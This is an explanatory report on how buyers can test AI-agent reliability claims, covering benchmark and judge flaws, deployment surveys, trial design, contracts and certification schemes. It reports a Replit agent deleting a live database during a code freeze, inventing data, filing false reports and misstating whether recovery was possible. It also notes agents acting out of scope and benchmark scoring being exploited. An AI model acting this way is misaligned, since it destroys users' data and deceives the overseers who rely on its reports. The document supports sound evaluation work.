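When no automated test can check an answer, a benchmark may use an LLM judge. WebArena does this for some tasks, and Zhu and colleagues found that its judge accepted an empty reply as correct when a question had no answer. This fault and loose text matching together raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points, so the figure isn't an error rate for the judge alone.

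In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, human engineers and AI agents both reviewed the benchmark's tasks, though not agents' work on them. The engineers' most common finding was that tests were too thin, which they reported in 9.4% of tasks. The AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found this in 4.1%. If LLM judges also tend to overlook missing checks, they will pass incomplete work.

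Changing the judge can change the score. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised test of questions about long documents, therefore recommends publishing the judge's model and provider with every result. A buyer also needs two error rates, which a vendor can measure by having experts grade a sample of the same runs. Suppose the judge accepts a share a of real successes and a share b of real failures. Then:

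true success rate = (reported rate − b) / (a − b)

If a vendor reports a 95% success rate, and its judge accepts every success and half of all failures, the true success rate is 90%, so the agent fails twice as often as reported. Wrongly rejected successes matter more as agents improve. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time and the judge rejects 3% of its successes, the reported rate falls to about 96%, and most of the recorded failures are the judge's mistakes. A judge that makes errors on 3% of runs is therefore little use for checking a claim of 99% reliability unless the vendor has measured those errors precisely.

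The agent's own account is a poor substitute for checking the result. One agent in Princeton's tracker succeeded in half of its runs on the clean airline tasks, but its confidence ratings differed from its actual success rate by 48 points on average. This suggests that it claimed near-certain success almost every time. A vendor that counts a task as complete because the agent says so could greatly overstate how often the agent succeeds.

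### Repairs and what they cost

Keeping tasks private makes it harder for models to learn the answers. OpenAI points to its own benchmark GDPval, for which experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, and describes the approach as resource-intensive. But when a vendor keeps its test private, buyers and others outside the company can't examine the answer key, as Cuadron and colleagues did with τ-bench's public one. An independent organization could hold the tasks, but buyers would then have to trust its checks.

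Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of their tasks, for instance by renaming data fields or introducing faults. An agent can't pass such a benchmark just by remembering an old answer. The benchmark's designers must write software that produces a correct answer for each version, which is easier for refund tasks than for research reports. One mistake in that software can invalidate hundreds of tasks, and scores from different versions may not be strictly comparable.

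For agents that change records, the scoring software can inspect the database after each run. Zhu and colleagues say the scoring should accept every correct final state and check that unrelated records haven't changed, and the tasks should be complex enough that trivial changes won't pass. The tester has to build a working copy of the system and list the acceptable results, which takes much more effort than asking a model for a verdict. A database check alone also won't reveal whether the agent told the customer something false.

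Closing loopholes can take little work if the benchmark is well designed. Wang and colleagues had one AI agent repair the flaws while BenchJack looked for new ones. After three rounds, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks on four benchmarks, and none on WebArena or OSWorld, though another attacker might still find flaws. Single repairs to SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench left both highly exploitable. When the agent being tested and the scoring software share an environment, the designers may have to rebuild the benchmark.

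Human review catches faults that software misses, but it takes a lot of skilled labour. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, about 5,100 reviews in total. The 500 problems OpenAI kept still included the 82 faulty ones. Finding them took at least 828 more reviews, and the SWE-bench Pro audit took another 1,430.

Auditors can save money by checking a sample. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes an audit of tests in which agents turn questions into database queries. The auditors corrected 100 examples by hand and re-scored 16 agents on both the original and corrected versions, which can show whether the errors affect the agents' ranking as well as their scores.

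Auditors who examine only failed runs will mostly find errors that made agents look worse. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* corrected questions that one system had answered confidently but got no credit for. This was an efficient way to find mistakes, but it didn't measure the benchmark's overall error rate. A buyer should read a random selection of both passed and failed runs. By the rule of three, if a buyer reads 60 passed runs and finds no mistakes, up to about 5% of the passes could still be wrong.

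## Evidence from use: deployment records and buyers' own trials

Records of agents in use come from the actual work that benchmarks only approximate. They include surveys of companies that use agents, accounts of individual failures and, in a few industries, counts of failures over a known amount of use. A buyer can't calculate a failure rate from most of these records, so they usually have to run a trial to get the missing evidence.

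### What users and builders report

In March 2025 the research firm CB Insights surveyed more than 40 customers of AI agents. Nearly half named reliability as a problem, making it the most common concern (Lazzaro, 2025, *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype*). One customer had received half-processed information and invented facts from an agent. Even a random sample of about 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and the agents these customers were using are now more than a year and a half old.

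In a larger survey, conducted between June and August 2025, Gartner (2025) asked 413 marketing technology leaders more directly whether vendors keep their promises. Of those with agents in pilots or live use, 45% said vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. The agents may not be the only cause, since half of the leaders said their own organizations lacked the technology and data that agents need.

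For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agent systems, starting with contacts at large technology companies and then recruiting more widely. They also surveyed 306 practitioners, reached through events at Berkeley, a meetup and social networks, and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were live or in pilots. Every question was optional, so some percentages are based on few answers. For example, the finding that 74% of teams rely on people to check their agents' work comes from 31 responses.

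Builders had the same main worry as customers. When asked for their top priority in development, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Pan and colleagues found that teams get agents into live use despite reliability problems by restricting what the agents can do. In the survey, 68% of the systems took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 20 systems in the interviews, 16 followed a workflow that the team had set in advance. One agent that investigates software faults could only write reports for engineers and could not change the live system.

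A vendor that lists hundreds of companies using its agent "in production" has not shown that the agent can work unsupervised, because people may be checking every result. Pan and colleagues' sample leaves out most failures, since they looked for systems that had reached at least a pilot. They present their results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as estimates of how common each practice is.

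The surveys of 2026 are bigger, but most of them count companies that have had a problem, which reveals little about how often an agent fails. The accounting and consulting firm EY questioned 1,754 senior executives in 25 countries, and 99% of their organizations had experienced a problem or near miss with an AI agent, according to GameBusiness.jp's *AIエージェントの問題やニアミス、99％の組織が経験* (2026). But even an agent that goes wrong once in 10,000 runs would have a 99.3% chance of causing at least one problem at a company that ran it 50,000 times. The same weakness affects a survey by the research firm EMA, which found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 2026). EY's more useful finding is that only 6% of organizations were equipped to notice a fault, stop the agent and undo the damage, a gap that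 a buyer can fix without the vendor's help.

Survey respondents may also mean different things by "agent". Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* surveyed 740 senior executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. 51% reported live agents, but Sinequa judged that only 24% had deployed a true agent. Sinequa sells AI software to large companies and gains from casting doubt on rival products, but if its estimate is even roughly right, many answers in other surveys are about chatbots and scripts.

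Buyers' trust is low, and it may be falling. G2's *AI Agents* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 business software buyers, who increasingly trusted agents with full autonomy, but only in low-risk work. According to G2, large companies rated vendors' internal reliability figures as the least trustworthy evidence. G2 recommends independent reviews instead, which it sells. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers respondents whose organizations use autonomous agents. The share who let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The June round of the same survey had 157 respondents, according to VentureBeat. In samples of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a 19-point drop. But companies seldom rewrite their policies in a month,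 and a different mix of respondents could easily have produced the drop.

### What one failure can show

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The company advertised its product as "The safest place for vibe coding", meaning building software by describing it to an AI. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

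The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) adds that, by Lemkin's account, the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. The agent also filled a 4,000-record database with fictional people, apparently despite eleven instructions in capital letters not to. On 20 July it broke another code freeze.

Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. The agent's explanation that it had panicked deserves no weight, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible account whether or not it matches the cause.

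A single incident can refute a claim that something never happens. This one also showed that a written instruction didn't stop the agent from changing live data, and that its statements about the damage were unreliable. A one-week trial would have ended with a very favorable review. On the seventh day Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, and the trouble started the next day.

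The incident isn't enough to estimate how often Replit's agent deletes databases. One deletion would mean a rate of one in 10,000 if the agent had handled 10,000 similar sessions by then, but one in ten million if it had handled ten million. Other customers may also have lost data without posting about it.

Collecting more incidents doesn't show how often agents fail. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them, an agent built on generative AI took the action, and 81 of those (24%) caused actual harm. That percentage covers only disclosed events, and harmful events are probably more likely to be disclosed. Kumar and colleagues state that the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates.

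A buyer can use the incident registry to check what a test leaves out. InjecAgent, a security benchmark with 1,054 cases, covers three of the registry's twelve points of weakness, and every case begins with an attacker. The registry contains 92 safety failures that involved no attacker. Replit's agent failed without one, so a vendor's high score on InjecAgent would have been no reassurance to Lemkin. A buyer can also turn incidents from the registry into test cases.

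The opposite mistake is to treat a benchmark's failure rate as the rate in everyday use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against this when it discusses AgentS4D, a test of workplace agents. In 66% of 6,560 runs, the agent completed the task but also triggered a warning sign that the testers had defined in advance. The testers chose the situations, so the figure doesn't predict how often a company's agent will do something unsafe. But it shows that a buyer who counts only completed tasks can miss many unsafe runs.

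### Waymo's record

A failure rate requires a count of failures and a measure of use. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that two rates can be compared only if the events reflect the quality in question, the operating conditions are similar, and the people collecting the data detect and record failures in similar ways. Their main example is driverless cars, for which Waymo publishes an unusually full record.

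Through June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By the company's analysis, they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. The reduction was 95% for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, but that figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

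| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |

Waymo's rate differs much less between cities than human drivers' rate does. Its San Francisco record would be only 66% better if it were compared with the Phoenix baseline. An AI agent's advantage over staff likewise depends on which staff the vendor compares it with.

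Waymo explains that it built the baseline from police records in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the 82% would be about 74%. The baseline covers all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so the result doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. Waymo lacks the data to adjust for time of day, and its record includes no driving in substantial snow.

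Outsiders can check much of Waymo's safety record. The company offers files with its mileage and the identifying number of each crash report, and American operators must send those reports to the federal road safety regulator. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, published its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

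The 81% is very close to Waymo's own figure, but the results for San Francisco differ. IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both can be right, because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property, but a company can still mislead people by quoting only the more flattering outcome.

Insurance claims provide another check because the other people involved in a crash file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. However, Waymo produced that comparison with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and the IIHS analysis relies on mileage that Waymo supplied. Quartz (2026)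 reports that critics want more independent evaluation, and that analysts note that severe crashes are few and that the cars use only roads Waymo has already mapped.

Other driverless companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes operators have, which lets it cover every operator that files reports. The comparison can show that an operator has an unusual share of rear-end collisions, but not whether its cars crash often.

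### Why agent vendors publish nothing comparable

For most driverless-vehicle companies, the missing number is the amount of use. Vendors of AI agents usually have that number but lack a trustworthy count of failures. Intercom can count the millions of conversations its agent Fin has had, but it has no equivalent of police reports for those that went wrong. A crash leaves damage and witnesses, but a customer may never complain when an agent wrongly denies a refund. One insurance team told Pan and colleagues that it learns of its agent's mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

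An agent's use is also hard to count in comparable units. Miles driven within one city are roughly comparable, but support conversations can range from a password reset to a disputed insurance claim. Few companies have a human baseline either. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 39% of teams had compared their agent with existing software or staff, and 26% thought no meaningful baseline existed. Much of the evidence is also in customers' confidential records, and no rule like the federal crash-reporting order requires vendors to disclose failures.

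A vendor could still publish a useful record for one narrow task. If its agent issues refunds, the vendor could report how many per 1,000 a customer company later reversed, alongside the same figure for that company's staff. The vendor would need a few customers to agree, and it would have to look for mistakes that nobody had complained about.

### Setting up a trial

Buyers can test the agent on their own work without waiting for vendors. They already have requests, records of what staff did with them, and people who can recognize a mistake.

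The tasks should be a random sample of recent requests from the buyer's own logs, including the confusing ones. If staff pick the examples, they may choose tidy cases that are easy to grade. Rare but dangerous requests, such as an attempt to redirect a large payment, may not appear in a random sample. The buyer can add some, but should score them separately so that they don't distort the success rate. Someone also has to remove personal details and set up a copy of the systems the agent will use. Lemkin's experience is a reason to block the agent's access to live data rather than rely on instructions to stay out of it.

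The vendor shouldn't see the tasks in advance, because it could adjust the agent to suit them. Keeping them hidden is difficult because most agents run on the vendor's servers, where every task leaves a record. The buyer can hold back half of the tasks for a second round and get the vendor to agree in writing not to train or tune its agent on any of the tasks. The buyer should also give the vendor a separate set of examples for configuring the agent, since a poor result may otherwise only show that the product wasn't set up properly.

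Before the first run, the buyer writes down what counts as success. For a refund, the rule might be that the right amount reaches the right account, no other record changes and the customer receives accurate information. The rule also has to cover cases the agent passes to a person, which the buyer could count as successes, failures or a separate category. If two employees grade the same 30 runs and often disagree, the rule needs rewriting.

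The buyer also sets the acceptance threshold in advance. Suppose the requirement is a 95% success rate and the trial has 200 tasks, each run once. The 95% confidence interval lies wholly below the requirement if the agent succeeds on 183 tasks or fewer, and wholly above it if the agent succeeds on 197 or more. With 184 to 196 successes, chance could explain any difference from 95%, so the buyer should decide beforehand whether such a result means rejection, acceptance or a larger trial. Otherwise, people who have spent three months on the project will be tempted to read it as a pass.

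Each task then needs several runs from the same starting point. Rabanser and colleagues' other tests are easy to repeat on a small scale. Staff can reword some of the requests themselves, so they don't have to rely on a language model to preserve every detail, and engineers can switch off the copy of the payment system for an hour. At three minutes a run, grading 1,000 runs by hand takes 50 hours, but a script that checks the database can do part of the grading.

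Finally, graders record how serious each failure is. Three levels are probably enough: the agent needlessly passed the case to staff, it made an error that staff can correct, or it caused a loss that is hard to reverse. Each level has its own limit on failures.

### Reading the results

Suppose a vendor advertises an agent as 95% reliable, and a buyer runs it five times on each of 200 tasks.

| Result over five runs | Tasks | Successful runs |
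|---|---|---|
| Passed every time | 150 | 750 of 750 |
| Passed some of the time | 42 | 150 of 210 |
| Never passed | 8 | 0 of 40 |
| Total | 200 | 900 of 1,000 |

The agent completed 192 of the 200 tasks at least once, so its pass@5 is 96%. Its pass@1 is 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 runs succeeded. Its pass^5, the share of tasks it completed in all five runs, is 75%. A vendor could truthfully quote the 96% and appear to exceed the 95% it advertised. The buyer's customers will each get one run, so the 90% is the figure to compare with the advertised 95%.

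If 180 of the 200 first runs passed, the 95% confidence interval is about 85% to 93%, which excludes the advertised 95%. Using all 1,000 runs narrows the interval only to about 87% to 93%, because they still cover just 200 tasks. The agent doesn't succeed 95% of the time on this buyer's requests, but it may well do so on other companies', so the trial doesn't prove that the vendor lied.

The eight tasks that the agent failed on every run account for 40 of the 100 failed runs. The buyer should first check that those tasks are possible and that its own answers are right. If the tasks have something in common, such as two bookings under one name, the buyer can send all such requests to staff. The agent's success rate on the remaining 192 tasks is 94%. That figure is biased upward because the buyer chose what to exclude after seeing the results, so the buyer needs to confirm it on the tasks held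 back for the second round.

The other 60 failures are spread over the 42 tasks with mixed results, so they are harder to predict. For those tasks, the buyer could have a person approve every request, add a check on the result or accept the errors.

The severity of the failures may decide whether the agent is acceptable. Suppose that, of the 100 failures in 1,000 requests, 80 were needless handovers to staff, 17 were errors that staff could correct and 3 were payments to the wrong account. At 10,000 requests a month, that rate would mean about 30 wrong payments. Three events are too few for a precise estimate, and even if they were independent, the true monthly figure could be from about 10 to 90. A buyer that had set a limit of zero wrong payments would reject the agent for unattended payments, but might still use it to prepare payments for a clerk to approve.

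Even if none of the 1,000 runs had produced a wrong payment, the true rate of wrong payments could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three. It could be as high as 1.5% if such failures are confined to a few kinds of request, because the trial sampled only 200 requests.

### Running beside staff and going live

A trial on old requests can't show how well the agent performs on current work, so the next step is to give it incoming requests while staff continue to handle them. The agent records what it would have done, and a grader scores both sets of answers without knowing which came from the agent. This gives the buyer the human baseline that most agent vendors lack. An agent that gets 90% right is an improvement on staff who get 86% right under the same scoring rule, but is worse than staff who get 99% right.

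This method works well for single decisions, such as approving an expense. It works less well for conversations, because the customer replies to the employee and the agent never has to handle what follows from its own answer. To test an agent in conversation, the buyer has to let it handle a small, randomly chosen share of live requests, with a person ready to step in. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed started with their own employees as users, since errors there do less damage. Teams that used an LLM judge also had experts review the cases where it had low confidence and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is the only way to find mistakes that the judge missed.

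Eden Zoller, an analyst at Omdia quoted by CIO Dive, argues that tests of agents have to run for long periods and cover varied scenarios. No fixed number of weeks will suit every company. A retailer that tests an agent in October, for example, learns little about how it will handle the returns that come in January.

The results no longer apply once the product changes. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break a working agent, because the team has built its instructions, harness and tests around the old model's behavior. One team kept older models running alongside the new ones for this reason. After each update, the buyer should rerun the same tasks, compare the results task by task and add some new tasks in case the vendor has tuned the agent to the old set.

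### Contract terms that keep the evidence current

A buyer can't retest after an update it doesn't know about. The contract can require notice before the vendor changes the model, the harness, the default settings or the company that hosts the model. Notice of new models alone wouldn't have covered the changes that made Claude Code worse in early 2026, which were all in the product around the model. The buyer also needs the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one. Vendors that update every few days will resist this, and a reasonable compromise may be to limit the right to changes of model and changes in what the agent can do without approval.

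The contract should allow the buyer to test the agent at any time, export the full record of each run and show the results to outside experts. A right to publish the results would also help other buyers. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without the vendor's consent. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after a researcher whose database tests displeased Oracle in the 1980s. A buyer that finds one in an agent contract can ask the vendor to remove it, particularly if the vendor advertises results from other customers' tests.

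Vendors' service-level agreements usually cover uptime, so a buyer that also wants a commitment to correct work has to define "correct". The buyer can reuse the success rule from its trial and apply it each month to a random sample that both sides can inspect. The threshold for a penalty should allow for chance. If an agent's true success rate is 90% and the parties grade 200 runs a month, the measured rate will fall below 90% in nearly half of all months. If the penalty applies only below 85%, the vendor of an unchanged agent would incur one in about one month in 100. If the agent's true rate dropped to 80%, the measured rate would fall below the threshold in about 95% of months.

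Small customers may be unable to negotiate any of this. They can still pay by the month, keep a set of test tasks and leave if the results get worse.

### Public guidance on testing before purchase

Government guidance supports this approach but leaves most of the details to the buyer. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organizations to demonstrate a system's performance under conditions similar to those in which they will use it. A benchmark score from a vendor's laboratory doesn't show this. The framework is voluntary and sets no number of runs or pass mark. In 2026 NIST also issued an initial public draft on evaluating AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework* (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) cites this draft.

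US federal agencies have firmer obligations. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, and many customer-service agents would not meet that definition. M-25-22 advises agencies to write continued testing and monitoring into their contracts, and to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features.

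M-25-21 also covers products whose inner workings the agency can't examine, which include most agents on the market. It allows the agency to send queries to the product and observe the outputs, or to give the vendor test data and collect the results. The first method is much closer to the trial described here. With the second, the vendor sees the tasks and runs the test, so the agency would need a fresh set of tasks to check the result.

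## How certification has worked in other markets

Few buyers will repeat a careful trial every time an agent changes. Many would rather rely on an outside party that examines the product and vouches for it to all buyers. Software, health care, aviation and pollution control have tried some version of this, with very mixed results. Much of the difference comes from four factors: what the examiner tests, who pays the examiner, whether the tested version is the one on sale, and what happens after a failure.

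### What a SOC 2 report covers

Business software vendors often show customers a SOC 2 report as evidence that they can be trusted. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a set of examinations that accountants perform under standards from the American Institute of CPAs, the main US accounting body. Controls are a company's safeguards, such as removing a former employee's access to customer data or testing backups. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), a SOC 2 report can address controls for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers how the controls are designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers how well they worked over a period of months.

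The company describes its system and lists its controls. An independent accountant then decides how to test them, examines the evidence and writes the conclusions. The audit report is about the company, although vendors often display it like a certificate for the product. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), points out that a Type II report was never meant to guarantee security, because it covers only particular controls during a limited period.

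A SOC 2 report is weak evidence that an agent works. An accountant might correctly find that a vendor reviews every change to its agent before release, even though the agent sends one refund in ten to the wrong account. Even for "processing integrity", the category that sounds closest to reliability, the accountant tests the safeguards meant to keep data processing complete and accurate, and doesn't calculate a success rate.

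### The Delve case

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software that helped companies get SOC 2 reports. It promised that AI agents would do in days what normally took months, and reached a valuation of $300 million. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused it of faking compliance (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The evidence came from a spreadsheet that Delve had left publicly accessible, with links to hundreds of customers' draft reports.

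DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak and found the same sentence, about security software on employees' computers, in 493 of them. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) presented this figure, the most widely repeated from the leak, as 493 nearly identical reports, but it only counts the reports that share that sentence. DeepDelver also alleges that little else differed between the reports.

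The 259 Type II reports are more damaging. According to DeepDelver, every one stated that the auditor couldn't fully test certain controls because the company hadn't had a security incident, lost a customer or made a significant change to its key staff. The same word was also missing from the same sentence in all 259. Many small companies could plausibly go three months without a known security incident. But if each had even a 5% chance of losing a customer, independently of the others, the probability that none did would be about two in a million.

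DeepDelver also found files that contained the auditor's tests and final verdict before the customer had supplied a description of its company, a network diagram or a signature. The auditor can't have reached a real conclusion without a description of the system.

In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied issuing reports. It said that it gave customers a draft, and that licensed auditors then independently tested the controls and issued the final report. It also said that shared wording was normal because many companies adopt the same standard controls, and that its pre-filled board minutes were templates for customers to edit.

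Standard controls would explain why the reports listed the same safeguards, but they don't readily explain why drafts contained test results, particularly results about events at 259 companies. DeepDelver alleges that audit firms simply signed the drafts. The drafts can't show whether that happened, and the best evidence would be the final reports and the auditors' records of their testing.

In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik later apologized to customers, wrote that Delve had fallen short of its own standards as it grew, and offered free repeat audits. Delve also removed some audit firms from its network and stopped all automation that touched auditors' work. Kaushik still rejected the allegations, calling them a smear campaign based on data stolen by someone who had bought Delve's product under false pretenses. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts,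 accused of fraud* (The Tech, 2026) reports that Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, dropped the company from its directory.

In February 2026, before DeepDelver's post, Journal of Accountancy quoted Terry O'Brien, of the audit firm Schellman, on template reports that were identical except for the client's logo. Software platforms were promising customers fast, cheap results and referring them to networks of accounting firms, which gives auditors a reason not to ask for more time or evidence. In April, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warned accountants that a deal with a platform threatens their independence if it limits their ability to set the scope and timing of an examination, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

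The profession has since tightened its checks on auditors. Under its peer review system, accountants examine the work of other firms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, may compare about five examinations led by different partners. Identical reports, risk assessments and tests can show that the firm didn't follow professional standards. From June 2026, AICPA staff planned to contact reviewers early in the process if the firm under review does SOC 2 work. By November the AICPA had also proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until mid-January, according to Journal of Accountancy.

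None of this has established whether Delve or its auditors committed fraud. AICPA says in a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor, and that it may discipline members or refer unlicensed firms to state regulators. The notice announces no findings. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that a class action naming Delve was filed in a federal court in California on 21 April 2026. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software and treats the allegations as proved, so its account needs to be checked against court records. A month later Chio, who runs a company that sells vendor checks, described the allegations as unproven.

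Some buyers made the problem worse by not reading the reports they received. DeepDelver recalls that quite a few large companies never looked at the report and just ticked a box. Others asked to see the underlying evidence, such as the results of a test break-in that had never taken place, and some of those deals fell through. A buyer can't spot copying from a single report, but it can ask for the evidence behind a few of the controls. Among other checks, IANS recommends asking how many clients the auditor examines a year and whether the auditor has a business relationship with the platform.

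### Testers paid by the companies they test

Testers can become lenient without outright fakery. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has a more formal structure than SOC 2 but a similar conflict of interest, because the vendor chooses and pays the licensed laboratory. The vendor writes a document, called a security target, that sets out what the product should do and which threats it should resist. The laboratory checks the product against that document, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work.

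Under an earlier American scheme, the government did the evaluations itself. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that making vendors pay for evaluations gave them a perverse incentive to shop around for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. A strict laboratory would lose customers, while a lenient evaluation would mainly harm the people who relied on it.

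In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two widely used British card payment terminals and found that a criminal could tap them with simple tools, such as a paperclip, to record card details and PINs. The banks' trade association described the terminals as evaluated under Common Criteria, which a buyer could easily have taken to mean certified, but the British certification body had not certified them.

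Government testing also had drawbacks. It was slow, so some products were out of date before they passed, and taxpayers paid for it. The countries that recognize each other's Common Criteria certificates have since tried to limit the laboratories' discretion by agreeing on requirements for particular kinds of product. Laboratories now have less room to go easy on their clients, but those clients still pay them for the evaluations.

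If a seal is easy to get, the companies that most need one may be the most eager to buy it. Edelman (2006) tested this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, using data on about half a million popular websites. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to sites that met its standards. Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, which automatically tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate for the other sites.

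The comparison doesn't prove that the seal made sites worse. A site could also send spam without breaking the privacy policy that TRUSTe had reviewed, though visitors probably didn't make that distinction. But sites certified by BBBOnLine, a rival scheme with stricter entry checks, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so Edelman's finding is evidence against lax certification rather than against all seals.

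In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of certified sites between 2006 and 2013, while telling the public that it reviewed every site each year. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review, so skipping the reviews may have cost less than doing them.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

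*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized experiment on whether a different system of payment would make auditors honest, which stories about bad auditors can't show. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

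The researchers took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so an unhappy factory couldn't withhold payment or hire someone else the next year.
- Independent engineers returned to some factories without the auditor and repeated a random selection of the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
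- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

In the other half, which kept the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they had passed 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%. Their readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

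Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Honest audits gave the regulator a reason to act, and the factories seem to have expected that it would.

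The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The central fee was also higher than factories usually paid, so auditors could afford to measure properly. A scheme that copied only the random assignment and kept the low fees might achieve much less.

Back-checks can be effective even when they cover a small share of the work. If an auditor falsifies ten reports and someone independently repeats one in five audits at random, the chance of rechecking at least one false report is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). Whether this deters the auditor depends on the penalty. Losing future assignments is a much stronger deterrent than having to write a letter of explanation.

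### When customers get something different

Even an honest auditor can test a product that behaves differently for customers. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in October 2002, which covered specified editions with a particular service pack and one additional patch. The security requirements also assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community", an assumption that doesn't hold on the internet. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and other versions of Windows. Installing Microsoft's patch was the right decision, but it technically took a computer outside the configuration the laboratory had evaluated.

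That gap can appear without anyone cheating. Common Criteria has procedures for extending a certificate to later versions, but they take time, so a customer may have to choose between the certified version and a repaired one that isn't certified yet.

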